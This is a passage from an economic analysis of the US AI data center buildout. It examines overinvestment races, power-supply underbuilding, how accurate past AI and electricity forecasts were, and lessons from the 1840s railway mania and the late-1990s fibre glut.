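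Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that a race or a bubble would make their estimate too high. They also repeat the calculation for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor. This does not solve the problem, because each company's spending still includes whatever it spends to get ahead of the others. The wide range of results, from an implied increase of 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, is another reason for doubt. Amazon's figure is low partly because its 2022 spending included warehouses, but it is hard to believe that AI has become three times as productive for Oracle as for Amazon.

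Combining the two papers roughly shows how much a race could matter. If the companies are investing 1.5 times the efficient amount, as in Rungcharoenkitkul's baseline, productivity justifies about $1,635 billion of their spending, and the implied increase in productivity falls from 2.7 times to 1.9 times. If they are investing three times the efficient amount, it falls to 1.2 times. Without further jumps, added GDP would be about 3% in the first case and 0.6% in the second, compared with 5.4% in the original calculation.

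A shared forecast can lead companies to build too much even without a race. If five companies reached the same conclusion separately, their agreement would be strong evidence for it, but it is little better evidence than one company's opinion if they all extrapolated the same benchmark trend or took one another's orders as a sign of demand. Lenders and utilities that treat the companies' spending as confirmation are relying on the same forecast.

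The estimate that productivity has risen by 2.7 times could also be too low. As Wachter and Wachter point out, firms with little competition may keep prices high by investing less than the technology justifies.

### Too few power stations

Electricity provides an example of too little building. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models the supply of power to data centers in Texas with a single owner that controls all the power stations and decides how hard to work on adding more. Each new station lowers the market price, so the owner earns less on every station it already has.

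Suppose the owner has 60 GW of stations and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour, which brings in $2.4 million an hour. If one more gigawatt reduces the price to $39.30, 61 GW brings in slightly less, so the owner would not build the new station even if it were free. A newcomer with no other stations would earn about $39,300 an hour from it, and might well build.

In the model, data centers add an average of 6 GW of demand a year to a grid that starts with 63 GW. The owner invests at first, then slows and eventually stops, even though data centers keep arriving. The wholesale price rises from $30 to between $46 and $49 per megawatt-hour in six years. The paper's formula for a grid with no new stations gives about $50, so the owner's investment barely lowers the price. If stations kept opening at roughly the pace of the past decade, the average price after six years would be about $33.

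The model exaggerates the shortage that Texas should expect, because Texas has many competing generators and Crosier and colleagues leave rivalry between them to future work. The owner in the model also ignores all income after the sixth year, which makes a station that could run for 30 years look much less valuable. But the mechanism could matter wherever a few companies own most of the generation. Those companies can build too little even when demand meets or exceeds the forecast. Households and businesses then pay higher prices, which benefit the owners of existing stations. More rivalry between generators would help to prevent this.

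### When customers benefit from the race

The two-firm table leaves out the customers. If both firms build large and sell all their capacity, customers get twice as much computing for the same total payment of 100. If customers would spend 100 at any price, the extra computing is worth about 69 to them. The firms together earn 40 less than if both had built small, so the net gain is about 29. If the extra capacity stands idle, customers gain nothing and the extra 40 spent on building is wasted. Whether the race is useful or wasteful therefore depends on how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper.

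There is some evidence that customers are benefiting. According to AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026), the price of top-quality AI collapsed in 2025 because American and Chinese developers were closely matched. The article cites research on British firms, which found that innovation peaked when competitors were at similar levels. Better chips and software also reduce prices, so rivalry doesn't explain the whole fall. Carpinelli and colleagues also described existing data centers as highly utilized in January 2026 and estimated that new ones would pay for themselves quickly.

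A surplus could help customers even if it ruined some of the builders, as it did in past booms. The Internet Governance Project (2025) predicted that many new data centers and chip factories would fail or become surplus within a few years, which would hurt investors and operators but lower prices for users. Customers would have to use surplus AI chips quickly, because chips lose more than half their value in three years at the rate of wear that Wachter and Wachter assume. Part of the cost of the surplus may also fall on people who don't get the cheap computing, such as a utility's ratepayers.

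## How accurate forecasts of AI and its electricity use have been

An order for computing capacity can prove prudent or ruinous, depending on how accurate the forecast behind it was. Researchers have begun to check past AI forecasts against what happened, and most of the forecasts of capability and revenue they have scored were too low. Forecasts of computers' electricity use go back further, and some were far too high.

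### Scored forecasts of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some of them experts and others *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records at predicting world events), about threats to humanity and the technologies involved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions whose answers became known. Four were about how well AI would do on three academic tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The least accurate forecasts were for AI's gold-medal score at the Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

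The four questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because better language models raise all four scores at once. The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. AI data centers are more like hydrogen than like exam scores in that they need physical facilities and paying customers.

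The AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecasts of test scores were fairly close. The forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but too high for a software test and too low for a cybersecurity test. The largest error was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion, compared with a median forecast of $16 billion.

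An outdated revenue figure accounts for roughly 40% of that miss. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have brought revenue to about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the miss came from revenue growing 4.8-fold instead. A planner who expects revenue to grow 2.5-fold a year when it grows 4.8-fold will be too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year and 3.7 after two years, which is about how long it takes to build a data center.

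In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed a broader sample of forecasts from the previous 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

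Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI appears to have solved one, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026.

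Some forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to 75%. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was slightly too low.

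| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey (Epoch AI) | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (hacking-competition tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
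| AI 2027 | OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Todd | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Superforecasters (Todd) | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

### Why the forecasts missed

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also treated progress as a steady gain in percentage points, which gives too low a forecast when scores are doubling. A score that starts at 2% reaches 12% after five steps if it rises by two points each time, but 64% if it doubles each time.

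Extending the current trend is generally a good way to forecast, but most of the evidence for this comes from subjects that change slowly. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a formula that extended the trend, or even one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

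How accurate forecasts appear also depends on which ones the scorer picks. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the most prominent public predictions, and by August only one of the five it had settled was right. Its misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Skeptics have made mistakes too. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a well-known critic of the industry, described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025. A collection of bold claims from either side will include many failures, because the people who make them tend to choose early dates or extreme outcomes. Surveys that publish every question avoid this problem, but they cover only the people who agree to answer. Todd's article mixes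 surveys with selected individual forecasts, including Todd's own, so its ranking of groups is less secure than its finding that most forecasts were too low.

### How far apart forecasts are now

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its AI forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

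Lifland and colleagues base their new forecast mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI's own contribution. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They had just written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". The new forecast could soon change too, since METR would not be surprised by a true speedup anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold.

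The panel that Todd joined expects much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey that asked about AI able to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100.

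| Forecasters | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI better than 90% of professionals in non-physical work | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Same | Median 2050, if before 2100, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |

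Definitions explain some disagreements about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. But the milestone in the first row of the table is harder than the one below it, and its forecasters expect it about twenty years sooner. The panel's limit on cost may explain a little of the gap. The rest is a disagreement about whether recent progress will continue. Sarma and colleagues note that people with the same training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often disagree in this way.

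Recent evidence favors the forecasters who expect faster progress, at least in the short run. In the spring survey, the experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. But accurate forecasts for the next year do not guarantee accurate forecasts for 2040. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship to their views on long-term risks. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically.

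For a utility, the width of the range matters more than its midpoint. If a utility started planning a gas plant now, the plant would run from about 2035 to 2065. Nearly all of the experts' middle range, 2039 to 2065, falls within that period.

### Capability, revenue and productivity

Forecasts of AI capability and AI revenue have both been too low, but the economic data don't yet show that demand will justify whatever companies build. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) describes the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large". He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how much the data center boom had added to output. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that was imported equipment, which doesn't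 count towards US output. After allowing for this and for the higher interest rates that extra demand brings, he estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market gains that came with it.

That estimate covers the effect of building data centers but not of whatever AI does once they are running, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is. It also comes from a single model, as Furman stresses. The model is roughly symmetric, so in it, if the building stopped and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

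Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI companies have grown extremely fast, while most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on productivity appears small so far, and the recent improvement in US productivity began before generative AI spread. Most forecasters got this right; Todd notes that they expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

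Large gains could still follow the small ones measured today, because companies take time to reorganize around a new technology. But data center owners have to pay their lenders in the meantime. By Furman's figures, the United States spends about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment in them, more than eight times the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July. The comparison is rough, since data centers also serve search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers, and equipment bought this year will earn money for several years. But it shows that revenue can beat every forecast in the table and still fall well short of what the spending requires.

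Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may also have been too high. If the July figure of $100 billion is close to the total, revenue would have to more than double in under six months to meet the forecast. A company that had bought capacity to match it could be left with stranded commitments, even though Todd's forecasts of test scores were much too low.

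### The 1999 forecast of computers' electricity use

On May 31, 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", in which Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that a lump of coal burned somewhere in America every time someone ordered a book online. The article, reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), summarized a report that Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association. Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity in 1998 and that computing as a whole used 13%, and he expected computing's share to reach half within a decade.

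Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, pointed out in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000) that Mills assumed a personal computer and its monitor drew 1,000 watts, when measurements showed 150 to 200. In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), Koomey and colleagues used measured data and better assumptions to reduce Mills's total for the internet by a factor of about eight, from 8% of US electricity to about 1%. Koomey estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the power used to make it.

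Growth in US electricity sales slowed as the internet spread, from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year after that. In 2002 researchers at RAND called the projection that computing would reach 50% of US electricity use "completely implausible" and expected office and communications equipment to use under 5%, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Energy End-Use Forecasting*. By 2010 data centers used about 2% of US electricity. NASEO, the association of state energy officials, has compared that figure with the Forbes forecast on a slide about its members' poor forecasting record. Mills's forecast covered more than data centers, but it was still many times too high.

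Mills overestimated computing's share of electricity use at the time as well as its future share. Mills forecast growth from 13% to 50%, nearly a fourfold increase. The same growth from Koomey's 3% would have reached about 12%, which is still too high but far less alarming. The AI Digest survey had a smaller error of the same kind because it gave its respondents an old revenue figure.

Koomey complained that journalists kept repeating the claim after it had been refuted. People often drop the caveats when they repeat a number. *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002) traced a rough estimate of what poor power quality cost American manufacturers, at most about $26 billion a year. Later analysts quoted it as the cost of all power failures to the whole economy, and one research institute used it to arrive at $50 billion. Mills also told Congress in 2000 that web traffic was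 doubling every several months. Claims of that type did more damage among companies laying fibre.

### Flat use, then growth

The next forecasts were also too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that data centers had used about 61 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2006 and would pass 100 TWh by 2011 if current trends continued. Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Berkeley Lab estimated in 2016 that use had risen by only about 4% between 2010 and 2014, to 70 TWh. Electricity use rose slowly even though computing grew enormously, because servers became more efficient and companies moved their work from small, wasteful server rooms to large cloud data centers.

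Shehabi and colleagues expected efficiency savings to continue and forecast that US data centers would use 73 TWh in 2020. In December 2024 they published new estimates of 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, the latter being 4.4% of US electricity use. By 2023, data centers had already made the easy savings and had started using AI chips, which draw a lot of power.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
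|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, 1999: computing uses half of US electricity within a decade | Data centers use about 2% in 2010 | Far too high |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2007: over 100 TWh in 2011 | About 70 TWh in 2014 | Too high |
| Shehabi and colleagues, 2016: 73 TWh in 2020 | 76 TWh in 2018, 176 TWh in 2023 | Too low |

Computers used two and a half times as much power in 2023 as in 2015, yet a planner who studied the forecasting record in 2015 would have concluded that people exaggerate how much power computers will use. A planner who now concludes from Todd's scores that forecasts of AI are always too low could err in the opposite direction.

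### Forecasts for 2028 to 2030

Shehabi and colleagues expect US data centers to use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity. The Electric Power Research Institute, which US utilities fund, gave a range of about 196 to 404 TWh for 2030 in a 2024 study. The International Energy Agency's central estimate for 2030, published in 2025, was about 426 TWh. The agency put use in 2024 at about 183 TWh, already close to the bottom of the institute's range for 2030.

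No meter measures the whole industry's electricity use, so these forecasters multiply estimates of how many chips companies will buy, how much power each chip draws, how many hours it runs and how much cooling it needs. Moderate disagreements about each estimate produce a wide range of forecasts. Future efficiency gains are especially hard to predict because past gains held electricity use flat for years and then stopped doing so.

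Confusing capacity with use widens the range further. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that 183 GW of new US data centers will be complete by 2032 and writes that they would double the electricity use of the residential sector. American homes use roughly 1,500 TWh a year, so the new sites would have to run at almost full power day and night. If they ran at 50% of capacity on average, as Shehabi and colleagues assume, they would use about 800 TWh. Estimates of how many power stations the same buildings need can therefore differ widely, even before a utility adds its own forecast for homes and factories.

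The gap between the low and high cases for 2028 is 255 TWh, the output of about 29 large nuclear reactors running all year. A utility that began planning a large power plant the day the forecast came out could open it in late 2032 at the earliest.

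## What railways and fibre networks show

British investors in the 1840s correctly expected train travel to grow a lot, and American investors in the late 1990s correctly expected the same of internet use. Many of them still lost heavily because they paid for networks that only much faster growth could have filled. Both booms ended long enough ago that we can trace the forecasts, the construction and the losses in full, and see who later used the networks.

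### Forecasts for Britain's railways

A British railway company needed an act of Parliament to make landowners sell to it, so it had to tell Parliament what its line would cost and earn. Specialists called traffic takers estimated the revenue. The first large wave of projects came in the mid-1830s. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), compares the 1836 forecasts for six of those lines with their results in 1843. The lines had cost twice as much as promised and earned 80% of the promised revenue, so they returned 4.5% a year on the investment instead of 10.3%.

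Traffic kept growing, and Odlyzko estimates that by about 1845 revenue was within 5 to 10% of the forecasts. This was partly luck, because more passengers came than the traffic takers had expected, but they made shorter trips and paid somewhat less per mile, so the errors cancelled out. Railway enthusiasts talked about the number of passengers, and almost everyone came to believe that traffic had beaten even the most hopeful forecasts. Investors therefore assumed that the estimates for the next wave of lines were cautious.

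*The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) shows how wrong they were. The East Anglian Railway in the table was an extreme case, but the typical line did only slightly better.

| Lines | Cost, forecast | Cost, actual | Yearly revenue, forecast | Yearly revenue, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six lines of the 1830s, in total | £5.7 million | £11.6 million | £1.05 million | £0.84 million in 1843 |
| Typical line of the 1840s, per mile | £20,000 | £30,000 to £40,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 to £1,500 |
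| East Anglian Railway, per mile | £8,786 | £18,342 | £1,070 | £687 in 1855 |

The errors in forecasting cost and revenue compounded each other. A typical line of the 1840s was forecast to earn yearly revenue equal to 10% of its cost. Using the midpoints of the actual figures, revenue was 3.6% of cost, and running expenses took perhaps two fifths of that revenue. Revenue would have been 5.7% of cost if only the cost forecast had been wrong, and 6.3% if only the revenue forecast had been wrong.

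### The Railway Mania of the 1840s

*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) reports that promoters made 63 applications to Parliament in 1843 and 562 in 1845. Parliament authorized 91 miles of railway in 1843 and 4,538 miles in 1846, although companies never built some of these lines. Subscribers paid a 10% deposit and owed the rest in installments when construction required it. Many were still paying long after share prices peaked in August 1845.

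Railway investment peaked at £44 million in 1847, two years after share prices peaked. The national government's whole budget was then about £50 million. Even in 1850, with investors in despair, companies spent more than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko explains that they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it and getting nothing. The same reasoning leads a developer to finish a half-built data center after demand turns out lower than expected.

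Demand for railways grew quickly. Odlyzko's yearly figures imply that total revenue rose from about £7.3 million in 1844 to £15.3 million in 1851. But the network tripled in the same period, so revenue per mile fell by about a third. The newest lines earned the lowest returns. An inquiry into the York and North Midland Railway found that the parts authorized before the Mania yielded 7.0% a year, those authorized in 1845 yielded 0.6%, and those authorized in 1846 less than 0.1%. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the company and saw them fall from £120 to £20.

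Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, measured shareholders' returns, including dividends, on railways that were already running in 1843. An investment of £1,000 at the start of that year was worth £1,898 in August 1845 and £1,067 at the end of 1850. The same sum in large non-railway companies grew to £1,566. Someone who bought railway shares at the August 1845 peak had lost 44% by the end of 1850, even with dividends included.

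Naive investors were not the main losers. Campbell and Turner found that clergymen and women, the stereotypical naive investors, subscribed only 1.2% of the capital for new lines, while merchants subscribed 30.7%. The top 1% of investors supplied nearly a third. Experienced investors chose better projects on average, but their presence did not stop the overbuilding.

### Whether investors could have known

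Odlyzko thinks investors ignored published evidence. Many railway projects were "direct" lines between distant cities, which bypassed the towns in between. Their promoters assumed that most passengers would travel from one end to the other. The science writer Dionysius Lardner published figures showing that the average passenger traveled only 15 miles. Newspapers reprinted his figures, but companies kept promoting direct lines.

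Campbell judges railway investors less harshly. They paid higher prices for railways whose dividends then rose over the next two years, so they could evidently predict dividends that far ahead, but no further. Three to five years out, the companies they had priced most highly tended to have the worst dividend growth. Campbell argues that few people could have predicted the potato blight of 1845, the financial crisis of 1847 or the number of lines that Parliament would approve.

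Both accounts can be right, because people could foresee the short trips but not the crisis. Campbell's result is more useful for planners today because it compares how far ahead people could forecast with how long construction took. Investors could forecast about two years ahead, but construction of a railway started about a year after approval and took several more years to finish.

### What the lines were later worth

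Dividends barely regained their pre-Mania level over the next twenty years, and later research that Campbell cites found that returns stayed low until the First World War. *The Economist* called the railways an honor to the country in 1855 but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures". People who bought the shares cheaply around 1870 did fairly well until the late 1890s. Travelers gained the most, because their journeys became much shorter. But the money could have bought a better network, since rival companies had built many duplicate routes.

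### Railroad failures in the United States

British railways raised most of their money from individual shareholders, while American railroads relied more on bonds, so their failures also hurt lenders. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company collapsed because it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific, a railroad through thinly settled country to the west coast. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and a long depression followed. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875, finished its line in 1883 and failed again in 1893. That year's panic also had other causes, including fears about the gold standard. About 500 banks closed, and over the next few years courts appointed receivers to run roughly a quarter of the country's track.

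### Internet traffic "doubling every 100 days"

Traffic on the main US internet lines grew about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, as people discovered the web. It doubled every 3.6 months, which happens to be METR's latest figure for the doubling time of AI time horizons. From 1997 on, traffic doubled only about once a year, but people in the industry kept quoting the earlier rate.

Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) reports that an industry association traced the claim to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, the owner of UUNet, one of the largest internet carriers. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in April 1998, relying on a white paper that drew partly on WorldCom's data and covered nothing after 1996. In a 2010 message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko wrote that UUNet's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network.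 If so, the industry had mistaken one company's network expansion for growth in customer demand.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that at this rate traffic would have grown almost 17 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would then have been moving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, when most had modems that could carry at most 28,000.

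Better traffic data might have helped. When AT&T was a monopoly, it published its traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve its expansion plans, but after the 1984 breakup rival carriers kept theirs secret. Odlyzko reported in early 1998 that AT&T's internet traffic had only doubled during 1997. The science writer Jeff Hecht says in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that few people in the industry paid attention.

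The claim directly influenced investment plans. When the carrier Level 3 discussed its third-quarter 2000 results with analysts, its chief executive, James Crowe, cited the doubling of traffic every three or four months as proof that fibre supply would fall short of demand for years.

### Why the capacity was so far out of line

Carriers made a second mistake by applying the internet's supposed growth rate to their whole networks. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of US long-distance capacity. Voice calls used 45% and were growing 10% a year, and private data lines used the other 45% and were growing 40% a year. At these rates, with the internet doubling each year, total demand would grow fourfold in four years. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko gives about the same figure for actual growth. If the internet had grown 16-fold a year, total demand would have grown more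 than 6,000-fold over the four years.

Carriers increased capacity about 500-fold in those four years. They laid enough fibre to increase the total length fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colours of light down the same strand let each strand carry up to 100 times as much. Without the new equipment, the extra fibre would have roughly matched the fourfold increase in demand. So the surplus came partly from technical progress, and it would have been large even with an accurate traffic forecast. AI companies run a similar risk if better chips or software sharply reduce the computing each task needs.

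### How much fibre stood idle

Companies spent $35 billion laying 100 million miles of fibre around the world in the two years to mid-2001, according to Deseret News. The figures later quoted for the share of fibre in use were all low, but they measured different things. Some come from Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, which reports a fibre manufacturer's objections, and others from Laser Focus World.

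| What was measured | Share in use |
|---|---|
| Fibre in the ground, 2001 (Deseret News) | 5% |
| Active capacity of US networks, 2001 and 2002 (Merrill Lynch, in Lightwave) | 3%, then 10.7% |
| All the channels the fibre could carry, about 2002 (TeleGeography, in Laser Focus World) | About 1% |
| Potential capacity of transatlantic cables, about 2002 (same) | 22% |
| Potential capacity of cables within Asia, about 2002 (same) | 4% |

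Leaving some of the fibre idle was good planning. Most of the cost of a cable route goes on permission to use the land and on digging, so it makes sense to put up to 432 strands in the trench and add the expensive equipment at each end as customers arrive. The builder who spends 15 on land and a grid connection to keep open the option of spending 85 later is doing much the same. Networks also needed spare capacity because internet traffic in busy periods ran at three to four times its normal level. The fibre manufacturer, which wanted to sell more fibre, made a similar point, and it was right that averages mislead.

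Nobody knows exactly when the spare capacity filled up, because carriers still do not publish complete figures. With 1% in use at first, traffic had to grow 100-fold to fill the capacity, which takes almost seven years at one doubling a year. A common industry estimate is that it took a decade or more.

Many of the companies did not last that long. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt, and NYU Stern listed Exodus, 360networks and Winstar among the other network companies in bankruptcy. WorldCom filed in July, after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Among the suppliers, the optical equipment maker JDS Uniphase, once worth $181 billion on the stock market, cut more than half its staff. An analyst quoted by Hecht put the dubious loans for laying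 fibre at some $250 billion.

### Whether overbuilding is a gift to later users

Some people find this history reassuring because the track and cable remained for others to use cheaply after the builders went bankrupt. For that to happen again, the asset must outlast the slump and suit the next user, and its owner must sell or rent it cheaply. The benefits of cheap access must also outweigh the damage the crash does through the banks.

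Railway embankments and fibre last long enough to be useful even if demand arrives late, but most of an AI data center does not. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200 MW AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion the building and $0.4 billion additional power infrastructure. If the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, 13% of its value remains after seven years, roughly the time it took for demand to catch up with fibre. Buildings and grid connections last for decades, but they make up only about a third of the cost.

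Even fibre was harder to reuse than it sounds. *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001) reported that Qwest, a large carrier, had told US regulators that lighting fibre cost one to two times as much as laying it. A company that got the cable for free would still have had to pay between half and two thirds of the full cost. Much of the fibre was also in the wrong place. The Richmond Fed noted that most of the overbuilding was on routes between cities, while homes and offices still lacked fast connections. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that networks in cities cost $1 million a mile or more, yet cables often lay unused yards from the buildings they were meant to serve. Location matters less for data centers, which can serve distant customers, but an old building may be unable to power and cool the newest chips.

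Fibre did sell cheaply. In 2003 a Singaporean company, ST Telemedia, paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which valued all the shares at about $400 million. The company had owed $12 billion. But owners can also shut networks down, and Light Reading's *Solution for the Fiber Glut* described how the industry was discussing switching off working networks that could not cover their costs. Shutdowns are more likely with AI data centers because they use so much electricity. If the price of computing falls below the cost of the power, the owner loses less by turning the machines off than by renting them out.

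The effect on lenders has varied most. The railroad failures of 1873 and 1893 came with banking panics that hurt people who had never owned the bonds. Lenders and shareholders lost enormous sums in the telecom crash, but the US recession of 2001 was mild and the banking system survived. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five largest companies' capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, so the AI buildout will depend more on outside lenders than it did at first.

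Even when all these conditions hold, the right comparison is with building later. Britain would have got most of its railways anyway, perhaps a decade later and with fewer duplicate routes, and carriers could have laid fibre as traffic grew. So later users gained only the extra years of service and any discount from the bankruptcies. For AI, the argument that early investment benefits later users is reasonable for buildings and grid connections where somebody else wants them, but poor for chips.

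### How large the AI buildout is

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the planned US data center buildout would cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. He finds that this is larger relative to the economy than the American booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecommunications. The $10.3 trillion covers 183 GW of data centers due by 2032, plus early spending on another 118 GW due later.

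| Boom | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| British railways, peak year 1847 (Odlyzko) | About 7% |
| US telecommunications, late-1990s peak (Wachter and Wachter) | About 1.5% |
| Five large US technology companies, 2027 estimate (Wachter and Wachter) | 3.4% |
| Planned US AI buildout, average for 2025 to 2032 (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 3.63% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the five companies' figure includes their spending abroad and the British figure is a conversion. Odlyzko wrote that the 1847 investment was equivalent to more than $1 trillion in the American economy when he wrote, which was about $14 trillion. On the same basis, he put the whole Railway Mania at perhaps $4 trillion, or about 28% of a year's output. The planned AI buildout, at 3.63% of output a year for eight years, comes to 29%. The Railway Mania may therefore be its closest match, though Van Nieuwerburgh's American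 comparison does not include it.

Many of the planned data centers may never be built, as happened with thousands of miles of railway that the British Parliament authorized. But about 60% of the planned $10.3 trillion in spending would have to disappear to bring the yearly average down to the telecom peak. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes "phantom" projects, for which developers ask several utilities for the same power and intend to use only one. It also cites an estimate that developers canceled $260 billion of projects in 2026, which is 2.5% of the planned spending, and reports that Texas and New York have halted construction of new AI data centers.

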